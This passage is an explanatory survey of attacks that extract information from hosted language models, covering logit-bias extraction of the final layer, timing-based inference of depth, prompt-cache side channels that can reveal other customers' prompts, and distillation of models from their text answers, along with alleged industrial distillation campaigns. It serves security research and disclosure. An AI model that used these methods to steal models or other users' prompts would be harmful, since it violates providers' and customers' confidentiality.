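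An outsider can narrow G down because most current models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer. The hidden states then lie on a sphere and the logits on a stretched sphere, or ellipsoid. Fitting that ellipsoid leaves only a rotation unknown. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) did this almost perfectly on a toy model of width 64. Carlini and colleagues had shown that it was possible in theory but had no efficient method for large models.

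### Rebuilding the missing logits

None of the commercial services that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned logprobs for the five most likely tokens, but a large logit bias B could push an unlikely token i into the top five, next to the token R that was already the most likely. If yᵢ and y_R are the two logprobs in the reply, then

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B.

In the toy model with logits (2, 3, 5, 1), C is the most likely token. Adding 10 to the logit of D gives logprobs of about −0.003 for D and −6.003 for C. D's logprob is now 6 higher than C's, and subtracting the bias of 10 gives −4, the true difference between their original logits of 1 and 5.

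Each query can cover four tokens besides the reference token, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries for every prompt. Finding the width takes far fewer queries, since the outsider needs the logits of only slightly more than h tokens. Carlini and colleagues reduced the number further by using the bias to make the model write the same token repeatedly, which produced a new set of logprobs each time.

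An outsider could still recover the logits through a more restricted interface. If a service returned only the top token's logprob and allowed a bias of only −1 or 0, an outsider could apply a bias of −1 to token t and measure the slight increase in the top token's probability, which gives the probability of t. Even without logprobs, the outsider can raise a token's bias until the model picks that token, and the bias needed reveals the logit. The best version of the method without logprobs took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the method with five logprobs.

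The five OpenAI models they attacked, with OpenAI's permission, gave these results:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | found, not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | found, not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

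OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the whole layer only for ada and babbage. After allowing for G, their numbers differed from OpenAI's by less than 0.0007 on average.

This was the first time anyone had taken precise parameters from a commercial language model, but Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, W has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million, just under 2% of the model. The model's width is probably more useful to a competitor, because it usually rises with the total number of parameters.

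### Why the method stops at one layer

The argument works only because a single matrix multiplication turns the hidden state into the logits. The layers below also contain nonlinear functions, so a new output there is no longer a linear combination of earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues think the attack is unlikely to extend directly to the whole model, though they don't rule out a different attack.

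Khilar gives a second reason: very different parameters can produce identical outputs. For instance, one can add two neurons whose effects cancel, and no query will reveal them. In one toy network, 1,792 of the 2,048 degrees of freedom in a lower matrix could be changed without affecting any output. The proportion is so high because that network's inputs varied in only 8 of its 64 dimensions, and it could be much lower in a real model. But in any network, an outsider can learn only about the parts that inputs use, however well they analyse the outputs.

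### What Google and OpenAI changed

Carlini and colleagues thought of the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on commercial interfaces. They told the affected companies in December. Google changed its interface after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited customers' use of logprobs and logit bias together, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive but still possible. Anthropic did not need to change its interface because it had never offered logit bias.

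The researchers also considered less obvious defences. One was to replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which would preserve one of the main uses of logit bias. Another was to add meaningless dimensions to the last layer and fill them with faint random noise. In a test, this made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide instead of 768. Adding noise to the logits may protect W better than it protects the width. In Khilar's toy model, the error in W grew in proportion to the noise, but the width was still easy to read when the noise was as large as the logits.

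### The case for leaving the outputs available

Finlayson and colleagues developed nearly the same method at the same time but drew a different conclusion. In February 2024 they applied it to a version of gpt-3.5-turbo and collected nearly 6,000 full outputs. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They still estimated the width at 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two and a few hundred corrupted outputs would have made the width look larger than it was.

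The second reason is sound, since errors can only add apparent dimensions. The first is weaker, because some models have widths that aren't powers of two, such as Babbage-002 (1,536), GPT-2 XL (1,600) and some LLaMA models (5,120 or 6,656). So 4,096 is a plausible guess, but the measurement supports only an upper limit of about 4,650. They inferred from the width that the model used around 7 billion parameters for each token, as other models of that width do. They added that the total could be much higher if it was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts.

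Finlayson and colleagues call the space of a model's possible outputs its image, and propose using it as a signature to hold owners to account. They took an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and compared it with the images of that checkpoint and of slightly earlier and later ones. The output fitted only the image of the checkpoint that produced it. An auditor who collects the image of a hosted model can therefore tell what kind of change the owner has made. If the scores change but the image doesn't, the owner has probably altered a hidden instruction or retrained only the lower layers. If the image changes too, the owner has changed the last layer. The same comparison could expose a company that sells an open model in breach of its licence, although a little fine-tuning would be enough to hide the breach.

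Their argument that owners lose little by this is convincing for the width, because knowing the width doesn't help a competitor build a better model. It is less convincing for full outputs. Once someone has collected the image of a model with a width of 4,096, each further full output takes about 800 queries instead of 20,000 or more, and anyone can reuse the image. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that this makes copying cheaper, but they regard copying as a known threat that exists regardless.

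### What the main providers return now

Owners have mostly decided against openness, for security or other reasons. Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's, but Anthropic's documentation page *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists logprobs, alternative tokens and logit bias among the settings that have no effect.

OpenAI still documents logprobs, but their availability varies by model. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested several models with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives for each token. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives caused a server error. One user later obtained 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, though not from its smaller version, so at least some of the failures look like faults rather than policy. These tests took place before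 GPT-6.

A user in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, says that OpenAI has offered no logprobs for its reasoning models since the first one, o1-preview. The user also claims that the logprobs OpenAI does return come from a separate calculation that hides some tokens. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but if it is true, anyone who analyses them is studying something other than the model's own output.

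Google introduced token log probabilities (logprobs) for Gemini, then stopped providing them for some newer models within about a year. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced logprobs for chosen and alternative tokens on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, and told developers that the model's reasoning was no longer a black box. Customers later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro had stopped returning logprobs from one day to the next. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt got none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash but still got them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google's newer Interactions API has no fields for requesting logprobs, according to *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

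The attacks of 2024 are therefore largely history for the newest models. Later researchers have asked what an outsider can learn with less.

### Number formats from 20 logprobs

A computer stores each logit in a format with limited precision. BF16 saves memory and time by using 16 bits instead of the 32 in FP32. For values between 16 and 32, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.125, while the steps in FP32 are about 65,000 times finer.

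Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in the 2026 ICLR paper *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, found that the gaps between the values a number format can represent remain visible in logprobs. Suppose a model has three tokens with logits of 20.125, 19.5 and 18.875, stored in BF16, which can represent only multiples of 0.125 in this range. The service subtracts about 20.725 from each and returns −0.600, −1.225 and −1.850, which look arbitrary. But an outsider who tries different constants will find that adding 20.725 turns all three into multiples of 0.125. With 20 logprobs, such a match is very unlikely to occur by chance.

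One request was enough to tell four number formats apart. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used FP32 logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. A competitor can learn a little from this about how OpenAI reduced its costs, but nothing about how good the model is. The logits may also be in a different format from the stored parameters.

If the owner stores each parameter of W in only 4 or 8 bits, an outsider could in principle recover W exactly, because only one choice of G should turn the outsider's version into numbers that fit the format. Carlini and colleagues point out that finding this G is, in general, a type of problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

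### Width, depth and size from a single logprob

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an interface that returns only the logprob of the chosen token. Its method, NightVision, needs neither logit bias nor a list of alternative tokens.

Without logit bias, the outsider sees a token's logprob only when the model chooses that token. NightVision therefore repeats each prompt until the same large set of tokens has appeared at least once in the replies to every prompt. The logprobs of these shared tokens form a complete table, with a row for each prompt and a column for each token, and the outsider can look for the width in its singular values as before. To make the replies as varied as possible, Ellis and colleagues set the temperature to 2 and used prompts of meaningless characters, including emoji, Braille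 and mathematical symbols.

The table needs more than h shared tokens, which takes an enormous number of samples. If all l tokens were equally likely, the chance that a given token appears at least once in N samples from each of D prompts would be

(1 − (1 − 1/l)^N)^D.

With 100,000 tokens and 20,000 prompts, an outsider would need about 870,000 samples per prompt to expect 4,096 shared tokens. The task is harder with real models because they favour some tokens over others, but discarding the least productive prompts helps. Ellis and colleagues drew up to a million samples per prompt.

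In tests on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters, NightVision's estimate of a model's width was wrong by 23% on average, and by 9% for mixture-of-experts models. The estimate was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve, but some estimates were wrong by 49% to 64%. For Llama-3.1-8B, even the largest number of samples was too small, and the estimate fell well short of the true width.

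Depth, the number of layers, comes from timing. Before a model writes anything it has to process the prompt, and in each layer it compares every token with the tokens before it. For long prompts this work grows with the square of the length. Ellis and colleagues write the time as

T ≈ α + β × L × ℓ² × h,

where L is the number of layers, ℓ the length of the prompt, and α and β are constants that they measured on models of known design. Suppose a 32-layer model takes 2 seconds longer to answer a long prompt than a short one. If another model of the same width takes 3 seconds longer on the same equipment, it should have about 48 layers.

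The total number of parameters then follows from the usual proportions of such models. With those of Llama-3 8B it is roughly

P ≈ 2lh + 13Lh².

For a vocabulary of 128,000, a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, this gives 1.05 billion plus 6.98 billion parameters, or about 8 billion, which is correct.

When Ellis and colleagues supplied the true width, their estimates of depth and size were wrong by about 50% on average for models with at least 3 billion parameters. Some estimates were much better, such as those for Qwen2.5-7B, with errors of 16% and 14%. For smaller models, the errors often exceeded 100% because processing the prompt no longer took up most of the response time. When they estimated the width themselves, the average error in size for the larger models was about 65%.

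Even with an error of 65%, an estimate can distinguish a model with 10 billion parameters from one with 100 billion, which may be all a competitor wants to know. The number of tokens required is a much greater obstacle. NightVision typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as the method of Carlini and colleagues. At $1 per million, 400 billion tokens would cost $400,000. At 1,000 samples a second, the largest runs would take more than seven months.

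The method also depends on settings that some providers have withdrawn. Anthropic returns no logprobs and treats any temperature above 1 as 1. The timing calculation doesn't need these settings, but it requires a known width, and the researchers tested it only on servers they ran themselves. A commercial service may split a model across many chips or queue requests, and either would disturb the measurement. Even on the researchers' own servers, the Qwen3.5 models needed a different value of β from the rest.

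### Size from remembered books

An outsider who sees only a model's text output can still estimate the model's size. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) relies on the fact that larger models memorize more of their training text. Nearly every developer trains on famous texts such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and *Alice in Wonderland*, so differences in how well models memorize these texts should depend mainly on model size.

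The test gives a model 4 to 24 tokens from one of 37 such texts and asks for the next word. For each text and each of six lengths, it tests 100 places, using five wordings of the request. It also uses four obscure recent works as a baseline for how well the model guesses when it has little to remember. The test takes 123,000 queries but only a few million tokens, about a hundred-thousandth as many as NightVision uses.

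Nikolić combined each model's scores into one number, z, that best captured the differences between models. For 19 open models that use all their parameters for every token (dense models), the size in billions of parameters followed the curve

size ≈ 41.18 × e^(0.62z).

A model with z = 0 would have about 41 billion parameters, and one with z = 2 about 142 billion. To check the curve, Nikolić left out one model at a time and predicted its size from the others. Every prediction was between half and twice the true size. A separate statistical test compares two models to identify the larger one, and about 90% of its positive results were correct.

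Mixture-of-experts models don't fit the curve, because they use only some of their parameters at a time. For these models, Nikolić gives a minimum size instead. This is half the size on the curve or the size of the largest dense model that the target clearly beats, whichever is larger. The minimum was below the true size for all 16 open models tested, but sometimes far below it, as with a trillion-parameter model whose minimum was 111 billion.

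The minimums for some closed models were as follows:

| Model | Minimum size, billions of parameters |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 405 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 217 |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 |
| GPT-4o | 111 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 |

The figure of 405 billion appears twice because the largest dense model available for comparison had that many parameters. Both models could be much larger. The figures also don't show that GPT-5.4 is smaller than GPT-5.3 Chat, since a minimum can be close to one model's actual size and far below another's.

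The figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a minimum of 9 billion parameters, helps check Finlayson and colleagues' inference. It is hard to reconcile with a dense model of 7 billion parameters, but it could fit a mixture-of-experts model that uses 7 billion at a time. The two studies may also have queried different versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The weakest part of the method is its assumption that size matters more than everything else about a model's training. Training a small model for unusually long on classic literature would make it look larger, while suppressing memorised text to avoid copyright claims would make a model look smaller. Nikolić excludes deliberate concealment of this kind. The test also requires the customer to switch off reasoning, which some models don't allow. But its results for open models suggest that owners cannot keep a model's approximate size secret just by withholding logprobs.

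### Prompt caching and other customers' prompts

Many customers begin every request with the same long instructions. A service can avoid processing them each time by using prompt caching, which keeps the intermediate values the model computed for those tokens and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way. This doesn't change the reply, but the first token arrives sooner.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* that this time difference can reveal what other people have sent. If a service keeps one cache for all its customers, an attacker can guess how someone else's prompt begins, send that text, and measure how long the first token takes. A fast reply suggests that somebody has recently sent a prompt that begins the same way. The guess has to match exactly, so it is much easier to check for a standard form or a known set of instructions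 than to work out the contents of a private letter.

To find out which services were exposed, the researchers wrote prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent. One account, acting as the victim, sent a prompt up to 25 times. The researchers then timed a prompt from another account with the same first 95% and a different ending. For comparison, they timed new prompts. They limited each reply to one token, so the total time was the time to the first token.

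Gu and colleagues collected 250 response times for repeated prompts and 250 for new ones, then compared them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 80% of the repeated prompts but only 20% of the new ones were answered within half a second, the gap at that point would be 0.6. Without caching, both sets of times should follow the same distribution. The researchers reported caching only if a gap as large as the one observed would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

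In September and October 2024 they tested 17 providers and detected caching at eight. Seven of these shared a cache among all customers for at least one model:

| Provider | Model | Who shared the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | text-embedding-3-small | all customers |
| Deep Infra | Llama 3.1 8B | all customers |
| Fireworks | Llama 3.1 8B | all customers |
| Lepton | Llama 3.1 8B | all customers |
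| OpenAI | text-embedding-3-small | all customers |
| Perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B | all customers |
| Replicate | Llama 3 8B | all customers |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | members of one organisation |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | members of one organisation |

Sharing within an organisation is less serious because the organisation chooses its members, but an employee might still learn something about what the chief executive has been asking.

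An attacker may be unable to tell whether a single prompt was cached, even when 250 attempts show a statistical difference. Gu and colleagues measured this separately with average precision, which is 1 when every cached prompt is faster than every new one. Most services scored between 0.7 and 0.9, so one measurement would often mislead. Replicate scored 1.00, based on a processing time that the service itself reported. More than half of the interfaces they tested disclosed such times, often in undocumented fields. These times exclude network delays, so they can give a cleaner signal.

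The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations. A provider could instead delay fast replies until they took as long as slow ones. This would still save computing power, but customers would no longer get faster replies.

Caching also gave evidence that OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-small is a decoder, though OpenAI had not disclosed its architecture. The service responded faster to prompts that began the same way as an earlier prompt but ended differently, which suggests that it reused cached values for the shared beginning. A decoder allows this because each token's values depend only on that token and the ones before it. In an encoder, every token's values depend on the whole text, so a different ending would change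 the values for the beginning too, and the service could not reuse them.

Separate caches for each customer would protect other people's prompts but would not hide this fact about the model, because an outsider can run the same test on their own prompts.

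## Training a copy on a model's text answers

An owner can withhold logprobs and fix every sampling setting, but the service still has to return text. An outsider can train another model on that text without ever seeing the original model's parameters. Developers call training one model on another's outputs distillation, and they routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own expensive models.

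### From prompts to a tested surrogate

The outsider starts by choosing prompts, which largely determine what the surrogate will be good at. According to natolambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, datasets for this kind of training have contained on the order of a million prompts, and finding them is now often the hardest part. To teach programming, for example, the outsider may need whole software projects with faults to repair, plus tests to check whether a repair works.

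The outsider then sends the prompts and saves the replies. Prompts that ask for a full worked solution give the copy more to learn from than prompts that ask only for the result, and the model's hidden reasoning is even more useful if the outsider can get it. The outsider can also have the model grade other answers or write new exercises.

The outsider then filters the answers. A program can compare the last line of a maths solution with a known answer, or run code against tests, and delete whatever fails. Essays and advice can't be checked this way, so the outsider may use a model to score them.

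The outsider fine-tunes a surrogate on the remaining pairs of prompts and replies. The surrogate is usually an open-weight model already trained on other text, just as the copies made with random words started from BERT. Finally, the outsider tests the surrogate on new prompts, collects more examples of the kinds it answers badly, and trains it again.

Reuters described a small case in *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (NDTV, November 2026). Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer said this approach is attractive because the developer pays for a difficult answer once and can train on it repeatedly.

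### The training objective

Training adjusts the surrogate's parameters, θ, to make this loss as small as possible:

L(θ) = −Σᵢ Σₜ log q_θ(yᵢ,ₜ | xᵢ, yᵢ,₁, …, yᵢ,ₜ₋₁).

Here xᵢ is the i-th prompt, yᵢ,ₜ is the t-th token of the saved reply, and q_θ is the probability the surrogate assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. Suppose the reply is "Paris is lovely" and the surrogate assigns the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. Their product is 0.1, so the loss is −log 0.1, or 2.30. If training raises the probabilities to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, the loss falls to 1.31.

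The formula uses only text that the outsider has saved and probabilities that the surrogate computes on the outsider's own machine, so it does not require the original's scores, parameters or architecture. The surrogate can split text into different tokens than the original does, because the outsider can convert the saved replies to the surrogate's vocabulary.

The surrogate can still learn the original's probabilities. Suppose the original answers a certain question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise. If the surrogate says "yes" with probability q, its average loss over many replies is

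−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = 0.7. An outsider with logprobs could have read that figure from a single reply, so withholding them makes imitation less efficient without preventing it. When Hinton and colleagues described distillation in 2015, they trained the smaller model on the larger one's full probabilities. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) therefore calls the word inaccurate for training on text alone, but almost everyone now uses it that way.

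### What the surrogate inherits

A surrogate learns whatever recurs in the replies, including habits that nobody meant to copy. natolambert thinks this is why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude. Mistakes carry over in the same way, so if the original always gives the wrong date for a battle, the surrogate will probably learn that date too. Filtering removes some of these errors, which makes the surrogate more accurate but a less faithful copy.

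A model's style is easier to copy than its skill. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's replies. People who compared the answers rated the copies about as good as ChatGPT. But tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics showed that the training had closed little or none of the gap between the open models and ChatGPT on tasks that the collected replies did not cover well. Later copies have done much better on mathematics and science, probably because they start from stronger models and train on long worked solutions.

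The surrogate has its own parameters, often far fewer than the original, and does not inherit the original's weights. The outsider also does not receive the original's training data, except for any passages the original repeats in its answers.

A surrogate often lacks the original model's safeguards, for two reasons. Some safeguards are separate programs that check requests and replies, and these remain on the owner's servers. Others are refusals trained into the model, which a surrogate can learn only from replies that contain refusals. Someone who wants a good programming assistant has no reason to seek out or keep such replies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) called it unlikely that copies would retain these protections. Seven months later, the company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) stated without qualification that they do not transfer.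 It added that in Anthropic's own research, distillation could pass on dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the collected replies contained little about either subject, but Anthropic published no measurements to support this. A developer can also train its own safeguards into a surrogate.

### Earlier copies of commercial models

Researchers worked out much of this method on image classifiers. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) sent a classifier photographs that had little to do with its task and trained a "knockoff" on the predictions it returned. The knockoff performed well even when its architecture differed from the original's. The researchers also made a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30. Atli and colleagues later tried to stop this kind of attack by filtering out unfamiliar photographs.

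*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) separates accuracy from fidelity and shows why training on a model's answers can't reliably produce an exact copy. Training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two models trained on the same data will disagree on some inputs. Someone who only wants a useful model doesn't need an exact copy. To copy a small network exactly, the researchers had to calculate its weights directly from its outputs.

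In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) copied two commercial embedding models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0. Search engines use such models to find the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. OpenAI's model returns 3,072 numbers for each text and Cohere's returns 1,024, so each reply contains much more information than a label.

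They collected embeddings for about 8.7 million web passages and search queries, at a cost of roughly $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere. The surrogates were versions of BERT with 110 million and 340 million parameters. Training minimised

−(1/n) Σᵢ (tᵢ · sᵢ)/(‖tᵢ‖ ‖sᵢ‖),

where tᵢ is the original's embedding of text i and sᵢ is the surrogate's. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way. An extra layer stretched BERT's shorter embeddings to the length of OpenAI's. The researchers put the total cost at under $300.

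They tested the surrogates on 17 search collections unlike the training data. The scores below are for the larger surrogates and measure, out of 100, how well each model ranked relevant documents in its first ten results.

| Original | Original's score | Surrogate handles queries only | Surrogate handles queries and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 52.8 | 51.9 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI | 52.5 | 47.4 | 46.7 |

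The setup in the middle column is useful to a customer who has already paid to embed a large archive. That customer could stop paying to embed new queries and, with the Cohere copy, lose very little quality. Replacing the service altogether lowers the score by five or six points. On searches of the same web passages used in training, though, the full Cohere copy scored 71.8 and the original 71.1.

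Tamber and colleagues also cite a search model that other researchers trained from the smaller BERT without copying these services. It scored 55.1 on a similar benchmark, against 55.4 for OpenAI's model and 55.0 for Cohere's. Copying therefore mainly saved effort, since a skilled competitor could have matched both companies without it.

### How much ability transfers, and at what cost

The clearest figures for language models come from DeepSeek, which distilled its own R1 model into several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token. Epoch AI compared the results on AIME (a mathematics competition for American school pupils), MATH (a larger set of competition problems) and GPQA (postgraduate science questions):

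| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14 billion parameters | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest copy kept most of R1's score on MATH but did little better than guessing on GPQA, where each question has four possible answers. Judging by MATH alone would therefore make distillation look much better than it is. The conditions were also favourable, because DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning and did not have to hide what it was doing.

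Epoch AI estimates that distillation of this kind takes around 4 billion tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, that would cost $160,000, which is very little for a company that trains large models. The savings in computing power are harder to calculate, but Epoch AI tentatively suggests that a developer might get close to the leading models' general abilities with several times less computation, and save far more on a narrow skill.

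The evidence for "several times" is thin. Olmo 3, a fully open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably much smaller than the models they come from, and in head-to-head comparisons people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Other tests, especially of factual recall, show a wider gap. Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, which is roughly what many Chinese developers face.

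Distillation may also be losing importance. According to natolambert, it is used mainly in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. Developers rely more and more on the reinforcement learning that follows, which rewards the model's own successful attempts at tasks. The strongest model also isn't always the best source of examples. Open projects have found it difficult to replace their existing source models with more capable ones, and sometimes a smaller model works better.

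### Alleged campaigns against Claude

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model, an average of fewer than 700 per account.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities the prompts aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | programming and the use of outside tools |
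| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive topics |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 1% of the exchanges. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* concluded that so little data would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. Moonshot's and MiniMax's use was much broader. Epoch AI suggests that MiniMax may have obtained as many as 100 billion tokens, 25 times the amount needed to distil R1.

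Anthropic identified who was behind the campaigns from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Its evidence of the campaigns' purpose is strongest for MiniMax. Anthropic observed the traffic before MiniMax released the model it was training, and MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

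Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic published the totals, its reasoning and one prompt that approximates those it had seen, but no logs or account records. The totals may include some ordinary use. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so even an engineer there who uses it only to write software breaks the rules.

In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, more than nine times the February total, and 23 million in the same months to Moonshot. DeepSeek accounted for 12.1 million in two weeks. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek had also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and saved the replies for training.

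Resellers known as "transfer stations" supplied much of the access. They open accounts under false identities, often with stolen cards or API keys, and sell access to them. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed requests for training data with unrelated customers' requests to make the data collection harder to detect. Some resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them. Anthropic named SenseTime as a buyer and accused MiniMax of secretly running a reseller through a shell company. A developer that buys saved conversations can train a surrogate without querying the original model, so limits on the developer's accounts would not prevent it.

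### The American agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese AI companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged that they used APIs, cloud platforms, shared subscriptions and transfer stations. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

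The advisory lists the models each company allegedly used and the skills it wanted. It gives no logs, samples or account data for these claims, and parts of the lists are hard to accept. The agencies state that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and the other two models came out after the stated period, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. Later updates of V3 might explain why the agencies named these models, but not the period they gave. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use.

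The public record also gives weak support to the allegation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. natolambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected Kimi K3. Anthropic's report of the same month mentions only one distillation case involving models of Fable's class. It describes Z.AI trying Fable and giving up, while its account of Moonshot refers to Opus. The agencies may have evidence that they cannot publish.

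The advisory also calls DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report had explained that the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments.

OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September, reporting related activity by more than 15,000 users that targeted its models' hidden reasoning and linking a central group to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Anonymous sources then told The Information, a technology news site, that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra for their latest models. IBTimes UK noted that no independently published logs or training data established this, and that similar outputs alone would not prove it.

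The evidence that is easiest to check comes from Chinese researchers themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents, and NDTV reports that the documents show distillation spreading from academic experiments into industry. In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. Such papers establish that companies train on American models' answers, but not that they used stolen cards or did it on the scale alleged.

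### The replies and the law

The six companies did not immediately answer questions about the advisory (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). Moonshot had previously denied developing its models through distillation. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited the country's progress to technological self-reliance and urged Washington not to make unfounded accusations (AP, *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*). Researchers had already complained in July that there was no evidence for the charge against Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

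Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments, a US official told Reuters.

Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and American companies use it too. China's commerce ministry countered that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. In at least one reported case, the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Kimi K2.5 has public weights, however, so this required no false accounts. xAI is a closer parallel, since Elon Musk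 admitted under cross-examination that it had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

American companies also disagree about what the government should do. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter defending distillation as legitimate and widely used. They wanted lawmakers to deal with theft through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks rather than sweeping restrictions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic compete with those models.

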